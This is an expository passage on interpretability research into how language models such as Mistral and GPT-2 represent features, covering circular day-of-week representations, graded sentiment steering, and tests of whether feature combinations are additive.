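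Engels and colleagues checked the circle in Mistral by giving the model phrases for intermediate values, such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projecting the activations onto the plane of the days. The activation for early Monday lay closer to Sunday, and the one for late Monday lay closer to Tuesday. There would be no reason to expect this if the days were seven unconnected regions.

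Graded steering offers another test. Tigges and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's continuation of a review became steadily more negative as they added larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction, which suggests a scale. A sudden change could have come from either a region or a threshold on a direction. Repeating the steering on many texts can distinguish the two. If the model applies a threshold to a single weighted sum, the jump will come at the same value of that sum in every text. If the region is enclosed, where the jump comes will depend on the rest of the activation, and steering far enough will move the activation out the other side of the region.

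When features lie on a curve, steering in a straight line takes the activation off it. Halfway between Monday and Thursday, for example, the activation is only 22% of the radius from the centre of the circle, where no day lies. Steering along the circle would instead pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) studies interventions along curved representations. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a blog post that reproduces the work, describes this "geometric turn" as a generalisation of the linear representation hypothesis.

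Combinations of features may be the most useful test for genre. Let m be the average activation for stories of a given genre and mood. If both features have directions and their contributions add up, then

m(fantasy, sad) = m(fantasy, happy) + m(sport, sad) − m(sport, happy)

A researcher can predict the fourth average from the other three, then check the prediction on sad fantasy stories that weren't used to find the directions. If each combination had its own unrelated region, the other three averages would not help predict the fourth. This difference in predictive power grows with the number of features. Twenty directions are enough to place all 1,048,576 combinations of twenty yes-or-no features, including combinations absent from GPT-2's training data.
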